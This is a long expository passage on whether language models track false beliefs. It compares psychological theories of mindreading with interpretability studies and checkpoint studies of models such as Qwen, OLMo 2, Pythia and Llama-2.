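In the false-photograph task, which the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik published in 1990, a child watches someone photograph a toy. The toy then moves, and before the child has seen the picture, the experimenter asks where the toy is in it. As in Sally's story, something records a location, the location changes, and the record stays the same. The child has to remember both places and avoid naming the toy's current location, but does not have to consider what anyone believes.

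This makes the photograph task a useful control, because someone who fails Sally's test because the story is too long or the real location is too tempting should fail the photograph test as well. *Specific brain activity during theory of mind tasks in autistic individuals* (2026) describes an influential account that attributes the social difficulties of autistic people to a lack of theory of mind. In 1992 Leslie and Laila Thaiss reported that autistic children who failed false-belief questions mostly passed the photograph version, whereas typical four-year-olds found photographs at least as hard as beliefs. The autistic children could evidently handle out-of-date information.

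Brain researchers use the same control. They scan people reading false-belief stories and stories about misleading pictures, and look for regions that respond more to the stories about beliefs. In 2003 Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher found such a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

Perner objects that the photograph is not false, because it correctly shows where the toy was when the picture was taken. Sally's belief is about where the marble is now. A signpost that someone has turned round would be a closer match, because it misinforms people about the present. On his view, success with photographs doesn't prove that a child understands misrepresentation.

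### What each theory leads us to expect

The accounts of mindreading make different predictions about which parts a system should use both for beliefs and for photographs, fiction and counterfactuals. Parts that only handle reading and memory don't count as shared, because every story requires them.

| Account | Beliefs and misleading signs or pictures | Beliefs and suppositions ("if things were different") |
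|---|---|---|
| Leslie's specialised mechanism | Separate | Separate, unless a character is pretending, which the same mechanism handles |
| Perner's general understanding of representation | Shared | No clear prediction, since a supposition doesn't misrepresent anything |
| Simulation theory | No reason to share, since a picture has no point of view to take up | Shared |
| Minimal account | No clear prediction, though a record of who last encountered what could treat a camera as the "who" | Separate, since a supposition involves no encounter |

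Simulation theory predicts that the same process handles other people's beliefs and one's own suppositions, because reasoning from another person's premises is much like working out what would happen if the trains stopped running. Separate processes for the two would be surprising in a system that simulates.

### Heads that respond to a mismatch

Photographs are an equally good control for a language model. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, Sahin (2026) compared how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handles photographs and beliefs. Matched sets of prompts separately varied what the character believed, where things really were, and which answer was correct, so a model that had memorised the usual false-belief plot would do well only when the three were related in the usual way.

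Sahin used causal mediation analysis, which alters the output of a component, such as an attention head, and measures how much the model's answer changes. Sahin also used representational similarity analysis, which compares activations across prompts. If a head tracks whether a belief matches reality, its activations should be similar for any two stories with a mismatch, even when the objects and places differ.

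One group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked differences between an initial representation and the current state of the world. These heads affected the answer whether the initial representation was a character's belief or a photograph. Another group in later layers retrieved the answer word. Sahin concludes that the model may solve classic false-belief problems with a general mechanism for detecting when a representation differs from reality, and that the results are evidence against both memorisation and circuitry specialised for minds.

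The retrieval heads are unsurprising, since answering any question requires retrieving an answer word, and the lookback experiments on Llama found a similar late step. The mismatch heads are more informative. For the stories that Sahin tested, they are evidence against a Leslie-style mechanism that doesn't handle photographs. They fit Perner's account much better, although he argues that an ordinary photograph isn't the best example of misrepresentation.

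If the same heads matter for false-belief and false-photograph stories, there could also be a simpler explanation. In both kinds of story an object moves, so a head could respond to the change in location without representing the earlier place as the content of a belief or a picture. The question "Where was the marble at the beginning?", which Baron-Cohen and colleagues used as a memory control, would help test this. If the same heads mattered equally for that question, they would be tracking old and new states of the world, and it would be an overstatement to call them detectors of misrepresentation.

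A mismatch signal also doesn't specify what Sally believes, just as a marker that Noor is mistaken wouldn't specify what Noor believes, so some other part of the model must represent "basket".

The thesis covers one model, and a senior thesis does not get the scrutiny of a journal paper, so the finding needs independent replication before anyone relies on it heavily. Steele and colleagues' companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, provides partly independent support because it used other models and tested more than photographs.

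### One subspace for beliefs, films and yesterday

Linguists disagree about whether sentences about beliefs, pictures, past times and suppositions have anything fundamental in common. Formal semantics treats them separately because they obey different logics. Replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" can make a true report of what Lois Lane believes false, but not a true report of where the man was yesterday. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier explained all of these sentences by one operation, in which a phrase such as "in the film" or "Anna thinks" opens a "mental space" where things can have different properties. Steele and colleagues tested which account better describes a language model.

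A typical item says that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, then mentions the cup again. Other items replace the painting with a belief, a dream, a film, the past, yesterday, a supposition, a possibility or something a person said. The causal tests used distributed alignment search to find a small subspace that controls whether the model gives the real colour or the alternative one. The subspace was learned from one kind of context and applied unchanged to the others.

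Let $s$ be the share of answers that switch to the alternative colour when the subspace is used on its own kind of context, $c$ the share when it is used on another kind, and $r$ the share for a random subspace of the same size. The transfer index is

$$T = \frac{c - r}{s - r}.$$

The index is 0 when a trained subspace does no better than a random subspace on other contexts, and 1 when it works as well on them as on the context it was trained on. Steele and colleagues decided beforehand that 0.7 or more would count as one shared mechanism. Random subspaces switched 28–38% of answers, so the index matters more than the raw rates.

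| Model | Same kind of context | Other kinds of context | Transfer index (range over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | about 92% | 0.885 (0.882–0.889) |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

Pythia passed easily. The other two models passed on average, but each had a run below the threshold. The sharing extended to a context that the researchers had left out of training, as a subspace trained on the past switched answers about the future in 81–90% of cases, compared with 27–33% for a random subspace.

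Transfer between belief and the two contexts closest to counterfactual thought, suppositions and possibilities, exceeded the usual transfer between different classes of context by 0.08, 0.03 and 0.09 in the three models. But subspaces trained on paintings transferred least well to other contexts.

A mechanism used only for minds would not produce this pattern. The link between belief and supposition slightly supports simulation theory, but the margin is small, and the same subspace also handles what was true yesterday, which requires no supposition. More importantly, the stories state every colour, so the model only has to select "green" from the text. It never has to reason from the premise that the cup is green, and simulation theory says the sharing happens in that reasoning. Perner's account predicts more transfer between beliefs and paintings than between beliefs and suppositions, but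 the results go slightly the other way.

As with the belief router, a simpler explanation is possible because each story has only two colours. A signal for "give the colour that isn't the real one" would work for beliefs, paintings and past days. It would closely resemble Sahin's mismatch heads and would not distinguish Anna's belief from Anna's portrait. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two such contexts differ.

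Their experiments on nested contexts used sentences such as "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", which places a past belief beside a present one, so "not the real colour" no longer identifies a single answer. In two sizes of Qwen2.5 and in OLMo-2, the router for each belief controlled answers about that belief and had no measurable effect on answers about the other. A painting inside a belief gave nearly the same result, with cross-effects of at most 2%. Models can therefore keep two unreal contexts apart when a question requires it. But the search trained each router to tell its context from the other one, which tends to find what differs between them and miss what they have in common, so the two contexts could still share a "not real" component.

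The models still have difficulty with possible beliefs. Given "X might believe the cup is blue" alongside a belief that it is red, they put 40–96% of the probability on the colour that X actually believes, as though "might" were absent. The difference between a possible belief and an actual one matters for predicting what X will do.

Another experiment, on Qwen2.5-14B, comes closer to testing reasoning. It compared colours that the text states with colours that the model has to work out, from what a character saw or from which of two things a painting depicts. A subspace trained on worked-out beliefs had almost complete control over worked-out paintings (0.996, where 1 is full control). Subspaces trained on stated colours transferred less well, at about 0.75, to both stated and worked-out colours. The swaps act on colour words, where they tend to affect any answer that uses the word, but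 that doesn't explain why worked-out contents should share something extra. This model may use the same step to get from a character to what she saw as from a painting to its subject. If the result holds in a second model, it would count against a specialised mechanism and support Perner's account.

### Units that respond more to minds than to bus timetables

The strongest evidence for parts that respond more to mental states than to other subjects comes from *On Emergent Social World Models*, in which Polina Tsvilodub and colleagues used the brain researchers' method. They mainly asked whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with pragmatics, the ability to grasp what speakers mean beyond their literal words, as with irony or an indirect answer.

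Tsvilodub and colleagues first tested 48 open models, with half a billion to 72 billion parameters, on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatic ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other (a correlation of .68). Larger models do better at most things, which could produce such a correlation by itself, so the researchers compared two statistical models of pragmatic scores that both accounted for size and training type. The one that added theory-of-mind scores predicted better than the one that added scores on grammar and sentence-meaning tests. General language ability is therefore an unlikely explanation for the correlation, but general reasoning ability could still explain it.

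They then looked inside 20 of the models. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 100 new stories in each category, imitating materials that had worked in brain scanners. One set contrasts false beliefs and frustrated desires with four kinds of control story:

- out-of-date pictures and other depictions;
- descriptions of people;
- descriptions of animals and objects;
- physical events with a hidden cause, such as a bottle that bursts in a freezer.

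A unit here is one number in a layer's output. The researchers compared each unit's activation just before the answer across the two groups of stories, and selected at most the 1% of units that differed most. They set those units to zero and measured how much the model's performance fell. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units that hardly differed between the groups.

The table shows the estimated damage in the units of their regression. Larger numbers mean a bigger drop in accuracy.

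| Stories used to select the units | Drop on theory-of-mind tasks | How much more than disabling unresponsive units | Drop on general language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight selection methods, averaged | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Beliefs and desires, against all controls pooled | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs and desires, against each control separately | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Beliefs of players in money games, against the games' outcomes | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
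| Harmful intentions, against accidents | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.08 |

On average, disabling units that did not respond to mental-state stories caused about three quarters as much damage as disabling the units that did. Most of the damage specific to the responsive units came from the two belief-and-desire methods and the money games. Disabling the units selected with money games caused the most specific damage, but it also caused the only statistically reliable drop on general language tests. For moral intentions, disabling the unresponsive units did at least as much damage as disabling the responsive ones.

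The most informative test involved no characters and measured entity tracking in 13 of the models, with questions about which of several boxes contains what. For most ways of selecting the units, including by their response to beliefs or desires, disabling them hurt entity tracking more than it hurt theory of mind or pragmatics. Performance on analogies fell less, or less consistently, so the damage was not simply a general loss of intelligence.

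This doesn't contradict the thesis on Qwen, because the two methods look for different things. Contrasting false beliefs with out-of-date pictures cancels out whatever treats them alike, so it would miss heads that detect a mismatch in both. One of the control stories shows a difficulty with this contrast. A transport agency reschedules Route 9, the old paper timetables stay in circulation, and the question is when the bus leaves according to the printed timetable. The old timetable misinforms people about the present, so it is closer to Perner's turned signpost than to a photograph. If Perner is right, the timetable story requires the same understanding as a false-belief story, and subtracting one from the other removes the signal of that understanding.

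The two belief-and-desire methods treat the controls differently. One pools them, which could let in units that also respond to misleading pictures, because the other three kinds of control contain nothing out of date. The other selects only units that respond more to the mental stories than to each kind of control, which excludes those units. The specific damage was 0.27 with the first method and 0.14 with the second, as one would expect if the excluded units contributed to it. However, the difference is within the margin of error, and the stricter method also excludes any unit that responds to beliefs but not to desires.

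### A few weights and the order of words

Yuheng Wu and colleagues (2025), in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, studied a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, instead of its activations. According to Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, they measured how much a small change in each parameter affected performance on false-belief tasks, did the same for ordinary language modelling, and excluded the parameters that mattered for ordinary language. The remaining set could be as small as 0.001% of the total, or about 70,000 parameters in a model with seven billion.

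Altering this tiny set caused a substantial drop on theory-of-mind questions in several models, while altering a random set of the same size had almost no effect. The models also became worse at finding where information appears in a text and at understanding language generally, so the drop alone is not good evidence that the set is specialized for social reasoning. The parameters were closely tied to rotary position embedding, a common technique that encodes a word's position by rotating its vector. After the change, attention that normally goes to the first token spread to irrelevant places such as punctuation marks. The researchers did not find the same sparse pattern in a model that encodes word order differently.

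So removing the parameters that matter for ordinary language did not leave a set specific to reasoning about minds. The comparison with random parameters is also weak evidence of a specialised function. Most parameters matter little individually, so changing any set chosen for its importance to some task would probably do more harm than changing a random set. A stronger control would be to repeat the selection with false-photograph stories instead of false-belief stories and check whether the same parameters are selected.

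Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says in a Stevens Institute of Technology announcement that the models use built-in patterns for tracking positions and relations between words to form internal "beliefs". This is consistent with the lookback circuit, which locates a drink by its place in the story before retrieving its name. Damaging position-tracking would probably disrupt that circuit and much else.

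### What would have to be specific to minds

These results count heavily against the claim that these language models answer false-belief questions with parts used only for reasoning about minds. They count against theory of mind only if mindreading needs such parts, and most theories don't say it does. Perner expects reasoning about beliefs to share machinery with reasoning about misleading signs, simulation theorists expect it to share machinery with supposition, and on minimal accounts a registration is a kind of binding between things in a story. Even Leslie's claim is about how people acquire the concept of belief, and a machine could acquire it some other way and keep it in general-purpose parts.

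Some requirement of specificity is still needed, because without it a program that stores old bus timetables next to new ones would have much of what a mindreader needs. Beliefs differ from pictures in how they change and in what they lead people to do, so the requirement should apply only to the steps that depend on those differences. Holding two colours at once, choosing between them and finding the right word are the same job in both cases, and there is no reason for a mind to have separate parts for them.

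A photograph never changes, so it is too easy to tell from a belief. A webcam pointed at the basket and the box is a harder case. It shows each move as it happens, and when the connection drops, the last picture stays on the screen. If Anne moves the marble after that, the screen still shows it in the basket, just as Sally, who has left the room, still thinks it is there. Both are out of date because the move happened after they were cut off from the scene. A record of what is on the screen meets nearly all of the three demands of minimal theory of mind.

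Suppose that Sally comes back, looks only in the basket and finds it empty. She knows there are only two hiding places, so she will conclude that the marble is in the box and go there if she wants it. Suppose instead that the webcam reconnects with a view of only the basket. Its picture shows that the basket is empty but not where the marble is. To get both stories right, a model has to represent that people, unlike webcams, draw conclusions from what they see and act on them.

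An experimenter could search for components whose removal makes the model treat Sally as a webcam, so that it no longer predicts she will go to the box but still answers correctly about the screen and the marble's real place. Finding them would be good evidence that the model has knowledge specifically about minds, which a theory-theorist should look for, even if the rest of the circuit also handles photographs. If the search found none in a model that still predicts Sally correctly, that would favour simulation theory, on which the model applies its ordinary reasoning to her evidence, or the modest theory-theory that relies on the same reasoning. The model would still need some way to decide that this reasoning applies to a person and not to a webcam, which reopens Leslie's question of where that distinction comes from.

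## When belief tracking appears during training and with model size

If a model treats Sally differently from a webcam, it learned to do so during training. Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved part-way through training, so researchers can give the same stories to each copy and see when the model starts answering correctly. They can also compare finished models of different sizes, although these often differ in more than size.

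### What each theory would expect

Theory-theorists who think children revise their theories, such as Gopnik, Wellman and Perner, expect children's concepts to change. Before the change, a child has a poorer theory and applies it consistently, so her errors should follow a pattern. Afterwards, every ability that depends on the concept of belief should improve at about the same time, including predicting what people will do and explaining what they did. Children should also understand desires before beliefs. Leslie expects no such change, so a model that improved gradually would count only against the child-as-scientist version of theory-theory.

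Simulation theory predicts that knowledge of the world will appear before belief tracking, because a simulator can't reason from Ben's premise about whales without knowing something about whales. Early answers about other people should lean towards the simulator's own view, and this lean (the $\lambda$ in the formula for the curse of knowledge) should shrink as quarantine improves. The minimal account predicts that a system will succeed early on stories about where someone last saw an object but keep failing stories about mistaken identity, such as Lena's search for Rex. Its wrong answers should be the ones a registration implies.

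All of the theories predict that a model will correctly answer questions about where an object is before it can correctly answer questions about where someone mistakenly thinks it is, so finding that order would not help to choose between them.

### Forty-one models and one set of stories

Three recent studies use the same 192 passages, which consist of 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. In one scenario, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he watches or while he is out buying snacks. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The model's answer is whichever place it gives the higher probability as the next word. The 16 versions balance what the character saw, how the last sentence is worded, and which place the text mentions first and last.

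*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models from five families on the passages. In 14 of them, what David saw reliably shifted the probabilities, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each completed one passage. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning reliably predicted accuracy.

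The researchers also tested whether patterns of word use alone could explain people's answers. If so, knowing what David saw would not help predict those answers once the probabilities that a language model assigned to the two places were known. But it improved the predictions for all 41 models. People's answers also depended more on what David saw than any model's did.

The verb affected people and models similarly. Both named the garage more often after "thinks" than after a verb of action, and the effect in people fell near the middle of the models' range. "Thinks" probably has this effect because speakers who agree with David tend to say that he "knows" something, so "thinks" suggests that he is wrong. A model can learn this from text. Trott and colleagues conclude that word statistics could explain how people respond to the verb, but not how they respond to what David saw.

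The second part of that conclusion depends on which models are in the sample, which left out the strongest commercial ones. The researchers accept that those models might do better, but consider them less suitable because their developers disclose little about the training. If a larger model trained only on text responded to David's knowledge as strongly as people do, there would be less reason to think that people need something that language doesn't provide.

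### Larger models and the word "thinks"

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models on the passages. They then followed OLMo 2 through pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to continue text. For each of four model sizes, they tested 50 checkpoints evenly spaced by the amount of text processed. They also searched OLMo 2's published training data for the passages and did not find them.

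The table gives accuracy at the end of pretraining, with each score based on 48 passages. I have added $D = t + f - 1$, the measure used earlier for steering. It is 0 if the model's answers do not depend on what David saw and 1 if they depend on it completely.

| Size of OLMo 2 | Last sentence | Right when David saw the move | Right when he missed it | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | "goes to get" | 77% | 25% | 0.02 |
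| 1B | "thinks" | 75% | 29% | 0.04 |
| 7B | "goes to get" | 100% | 4% | 0.04 |
| 7B | "thinks" | 69% | 56% | 0.25 |
| 13B | "goes to get" | 90% | 54% | 0.44 |
| 13B | "thinks" | 19% | 94% | 0.13 |
| 32B | "goes to get" | 75% | 83% | 0.58 |
| 32B | "thinks" | 35% | 98% | 0.33 |

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts a case as right only if the model answers both wordings correctly. By this measure, results for true and false beliefs diverge during pretraining, and the two smaller models end up better at true beliefs while the two larger ones end up better at false beliefs. Like the smaller models, young children find false beliefs harder, but adults do slightly worse on the true-belief versions of these passages.

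The verb causes most of the reversal. After "David thinks", OLMo 2 13B named the garage in 81% of the passages in which David had just watched Marta move the wine to the fridge. With "goes to get", $D$ rises from 0.02 in the smallest model to 0.58 in the largest, so the larger models' answers do depend more on what David saw. The low value for 7B may hide some sensitivity to what he saw, because that model named the fridge in nearly every passage and small differences in its probabilities would not have changed its answers.

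The results for "goes to get" are consistent with a pull towards reality that weakens as models get larger. When David had missed the move, the 7B model sent him to the fridge 96% of the time and the 32B model only 17% of the time. But after "thinks", the larger models err in the opposite direction, naming a place that neither David's information nor the model's supports. Failed quarantine can't produce that error, because David and the model have the same information.

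The results are also evidence against a single belief variable determining all the answers. If what David thinks and where he goes both depended on the same state, the sentences about each should have the same ending. For OLMo 2 13B, the endings differed in at least 34 of the 48 matched pairs in which David saw the move. A defender of theory-theory could reply that the word "thinks" affects people's answers too, so the model may represent David's belief correctly and then misread the question as a hint that he is wrong.

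To test whether the verb causes these errors, Kouwenhoven and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between matched "thinks" and "goes to get" passages in OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They computed each vector from 11 scenarios and used it to steer the model on the twelfth. Adding the vector to "goes to get" passages improved answers about false beliefs and worsened answers about true beliefs. Subtracting it from "thinks" passages had the reverse effect. A vector that selected David's belief would not change the true-belief answers, so this one looks more like the push away from reality that could explain some of Zhu and colleagues' results. True-belief stories would also be a useful test of the belief router, because the belief always differs from the truth in the stories Steele and colleagues used to find the router.

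Training after pretraining changes the pattern but doesn't remove it. Across the 17 models, instruction tuning improved answers about false beliefs after "goes to get", but further reasoning training made them worse. In OLMo 2 32B, post-training lowered accuracy on true beliefs.

### What comes first in training

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) compared OLMo 2 with Pythia in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, using checkpoints that covered early training more densely. The Pythia models were trained on about 299 billion tokens, while the OLMo 2 models were trained on between 3.9 and 5 trillion in the first stage of pretraining alone. Pythia stayed at chance at every size, up to 12 billion parameters. OLMo 2 1B also failed to improve, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B models improved, and only late in that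 stage. In these models, size helped only with enough training text, which is hard to see when comparing finished models.

To find out what the models learn first, Rivière and colleagues added questions about the facts of each story: where the wine was at the start and at the end, who put it in its first location and who moved it. OLMo 2 13B learned to report both locations, and who had moved the wine, before it improved on questions about false beliefs.

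Grammar comes earlier still. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave OLMo 2 7B a sample from BLiMP, a benchmark in which a model should prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. It passed 80% after reading about 25 billion tokens, but took at least 300 billion to settle above chance on the false-belief passages. (The shares of training quoted in the paper's main text do not agree with one another, though the order is clear.)

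Some of the errors are harder to reconcile with any of the theories. When asked who put the wine in the garage, OLMo 2 13B tended to name Marta instead of David throughout pretraining. At the end of the first stage, it also favoured "garage" to complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the", although she had moved the wine to the fridge herself. This preference was stronger when David had missed the move, as if Marta had missed it too. Minimal accounts require a separate record for each character, and the other two theories require the model to keep David's belief apart from Marta's. A model with a simple reality bias would have been right about Marta's belief, because she knows where the wine is.

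Near the end of the first stage of training, OLMo 2 13B's accuracy rose suddenly on false beliefs after "goes to get" and fell suddenly on true beliefs after "thinks". The probabilities also shifted abruptly, so the suddenness isn't just an effect of counting answers as right or wrong. These changes resemble a change of concept, but acquiring the concept of belief should not make true beliefs harder to report. A general shift towards naming the original place would produce both changes at once.

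That shift may be only part of the explanation. For "goes to get", the averages Rivière and colleagues report over their checkpoints give a $D$ of 0.08, compared with 0.44 at the end of pretraining in the other study. So the model probably also came to rely more on what David saw, though a general shift alone can raise $D$ if the model already had some of that information.

### A boundary between three and seven billion parameters

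Steele and colleagues studied the slot and router in models with at least seven billion parameters because smaller models failed stories like Carol's, in which she sees only one of two people paint a cup. A model could answer correctly whenever Carol saw the second painter just by naming the last colour in the text. The researchers therefore randomised the order and measured the order gap, the difference in accuracy between stories where the painter she saw went last and those where that painter went first.

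Qwen2.5-3B answered 87% of the questions correctly, but its accuracy differed by 28 points between the two orders. Pythia-2.8b followed the order, and its accuracy halved when the painter Carol saw went first. Falcon3-3B was unreliable overall. Three models with seven billion parameters solved the task in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes. Only the Qwen family has models at both three and seven billion parameters, so differences between families may explain part of the contrast between the smaller and larger models.

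The boundary also depends on the prompt. With four solved examples, Qwen2.5-3B still scored 87%, but the order no longer mattered. So it could work out Carol's belief from what she saw, but needed the examples to show it. When the story contained both a belief and a conflicting fact, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", solved examples raised the base 7B model's score to 95%. But they taught the 3B model to rely on the order of the sentences, and its answers about beliefs got worse.

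The larger Qwen model therefore seems to have gained the ability to keep track of a belief that conflicts with a fact. Simulation theorists could call this quarantine, which they expect to improve with development. But any system has to keep the believed and actual colours apart, and a smaller model may have trouble with all kinds of conflicting information. Giving the smaller model "Yesterday the cup was blue. Today it is red" would test this, because the story contains the same conflict but doesn't involve anyone's belief.

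The ability to track nested beliefs appears later. Without hints, base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, while most instruction-tuned models passed from about seven billion. Instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 9% to 94%. A step-by-step prompt helped the base version at least as much, so tuning may have changed when the model uses the ability more than whether it has it. The size at which models pass can also depend on the story. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on stories about an object's colour, but only 57–65% on stories about a moved object, where it mostly answered according to the order in which the text mentioned the two places.

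### Growth inside the models

A model that starts to answer correctly may have acquired a new representation, or it may have started to use one it already had. Bortoletto and colleagues examined the representations directly in 12 models. They used Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version, and six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, one of them instruction-tuned. As in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, one set of linear probes predicted whether a statement about a BigToM story was true, and another predicted whether a character believed it. These probes used the residual stream at every layer, whereas Zhu and colleagues' probes used individual attention heads.

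Probes for the truth worked in almost every model, usually from the first layers, and even Pythia-70M reached 95%. Probes for Noor's belief did badly in the early layers and better in the middle ones. Their accuracy generally rose with model size, reaching about 80% in Llama-2 13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that this gap arose because Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text. That is consistent with Pythia's failure on David's wine.

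The same order, with the truth before belief, may not support simulation theory. A model with 70 million parameters can't answer many questions about stories, so its probe may have picked up a shallow cue, such as whether the statement repeats words from the last event. That cue would match the reader's view in these stories even if the model didn't understand them.

A linear probe for Noor's belief, like Zhu and colleagues' probes, can reach 75% accuracy even if the model never computes what she believes. Only accuracy above 75% is evidence that the model represents her belief. Llama-2 13B narrowly exceeds this threshold, and Pythia-12B does not.

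Fine-tuning seemed to help smaller models as much as doubling their size. The probe for the chat version of Llama-2 7B scored up to 29 points higher than the probe for the base version, and it also beat the probe for the base 13B model. Fine-tuning raised the score for Pythia-6.9B by up to 26 points, to the level of Pythia-12B. These maximum gains may overstate the improvement. If the tuned Pythia model scored near 60%, a 26-point gain means the base model scored about 34%, which is worse than guessing. So the largest gains probably come from layers where the base model's probe had overfitted its training stories. Fine-tuning made little difference for Llama-2 70B.

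The largest probes had 16,385 parameters, which raises the worry that they could find a pattern in any data. Two controls address this. One was the test with shuffled labels. In the other, Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the activations to the few directions along which they vary most, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. This makes overfitting an unlikely explanation for the successful probes, but it doesn't show that the probes read beliefs, because a shallow cue could also lie along one of those directions.

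The probes were also sensitive to the prompt. The researchers varied it in four ways, two of which they expected to harm accuracy and two to help:

- adding ten random tokens to the statement;
- adding a second statement taken from a different story;
- specifying that the statement is about the end of the story;
- stating what Noor believed at the start.

Some of these changes lowered the accuracy for Noor's belief. A probe trained on one wording could fail on another because the model lost track of her belief or because it stored the belief in a different direction. The model could still answer only in the second case. Theory-theory predicts a state that doesn't depend on wording, so either explanation would count against it. Losing track of the belief would also count against the other two theories.

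Editing a model's activations can help distinguish having a representation from using it. Bortoletto and colleagues added their contrastive vectors at every position of the answer and compared the probabilities the model gave each option. For Llama-2 70B, this takes 80 vectors, whereas steering individual attention heads would take 5,120 probes. The edits corrected many wrong answers. If the vectors only amplified what the models already stored about Noor, then the models represented Noor's belief before they could use it to answer. But a general push towards one kind of answer could also have corrected those errors.

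Steele and colleagues offer evidence that tuning sometimes leaves a representation unchanged. The directions that encode a colour in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B matched those in the base model as closely as the directions from two searches within one model match each other. This can be reconciled with the large gains that Bortoletto's team found, because the two studies measure different things. The Qwen directions encode a value that the text supplies, while the probe for Noor's belief has to detect a conclusion that the model draws from what she saw. Tuning may improve how models draw that conclusion without changing how they store it.

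Neither checkpoint study examined a model's activations part-way through training, and Bortoletto's team probed only finished models. OLMo 2 and Pythia both have public checkpoints, so an experimenter could train a belief probe at each checkpoint and compare its accuracy with that of the model's false-belief answers. If the probe passed 75% well before the answers improved, the late improvement would come from a change in how the model uses its record of Noor's belief. If both improved together, the answers' late improvement would be a better guide to when the model learned to track beliefs.

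### Patterns that would favour one theory

Simulation theory predicts that once a model can handle stories about mistaken beliefs, each fact it learns will become available at the same time for questions about the world and questions about what someone thinks. Training checkpoints are well suited to testing this, because models learn different facts at different times. For example, an experimenter could find the first checkpoint that answers "lungs" when asked how whales breathe, and the first that answers "lungs" when asked how Ben, who has mistaken a shark for a whale, thinks the animal breathes. If the delay between the two varied from fact to fact, that would suggest a separate store of what people believe. If there were no delays, the result would fit both simulation theory and the modest version of theory-theory, since both draw on the model's own knowledge.

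For theory-theory, the best evidence would be a stage of training in which the model consistently gives a wrong answer that also differs from the truth. In Ruffman's bead task, for example, children who think that ignorant people must be wrong say that the adult expects a red bead. Suppose a model made this mistake at several checkpoints in a row, in stories about beads, milk and train times, and then stopped making it in all of them at about the same point. A new rule about belief would explain that better than improved quarantine, because a model whose quarantine failed should answer "green", the bead's true colour. A probe trained on beliefs from seeing should also start to work on beliefs from hearsay at that point. A sudden rise in accuracy would be much weaker evidence, as the change in OLMo 2 13B shows.

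The minimal account predicts a period in which the model answers correctly about Maxi's chocolate but says Lena will go to the café, where she last saw Tom, although she doesn't know that he is Rex. The wrong answer has to be the café, because choosing the library, where the man really is, would show only a reality bias, and random answers might mean the story is too long for the model. All 192 passages about objects like David's wine concern who saw the object being moved, so neither checkpoint study could have found this stage. Testing the same checkpoints on Lena's story would be enough to look for it.
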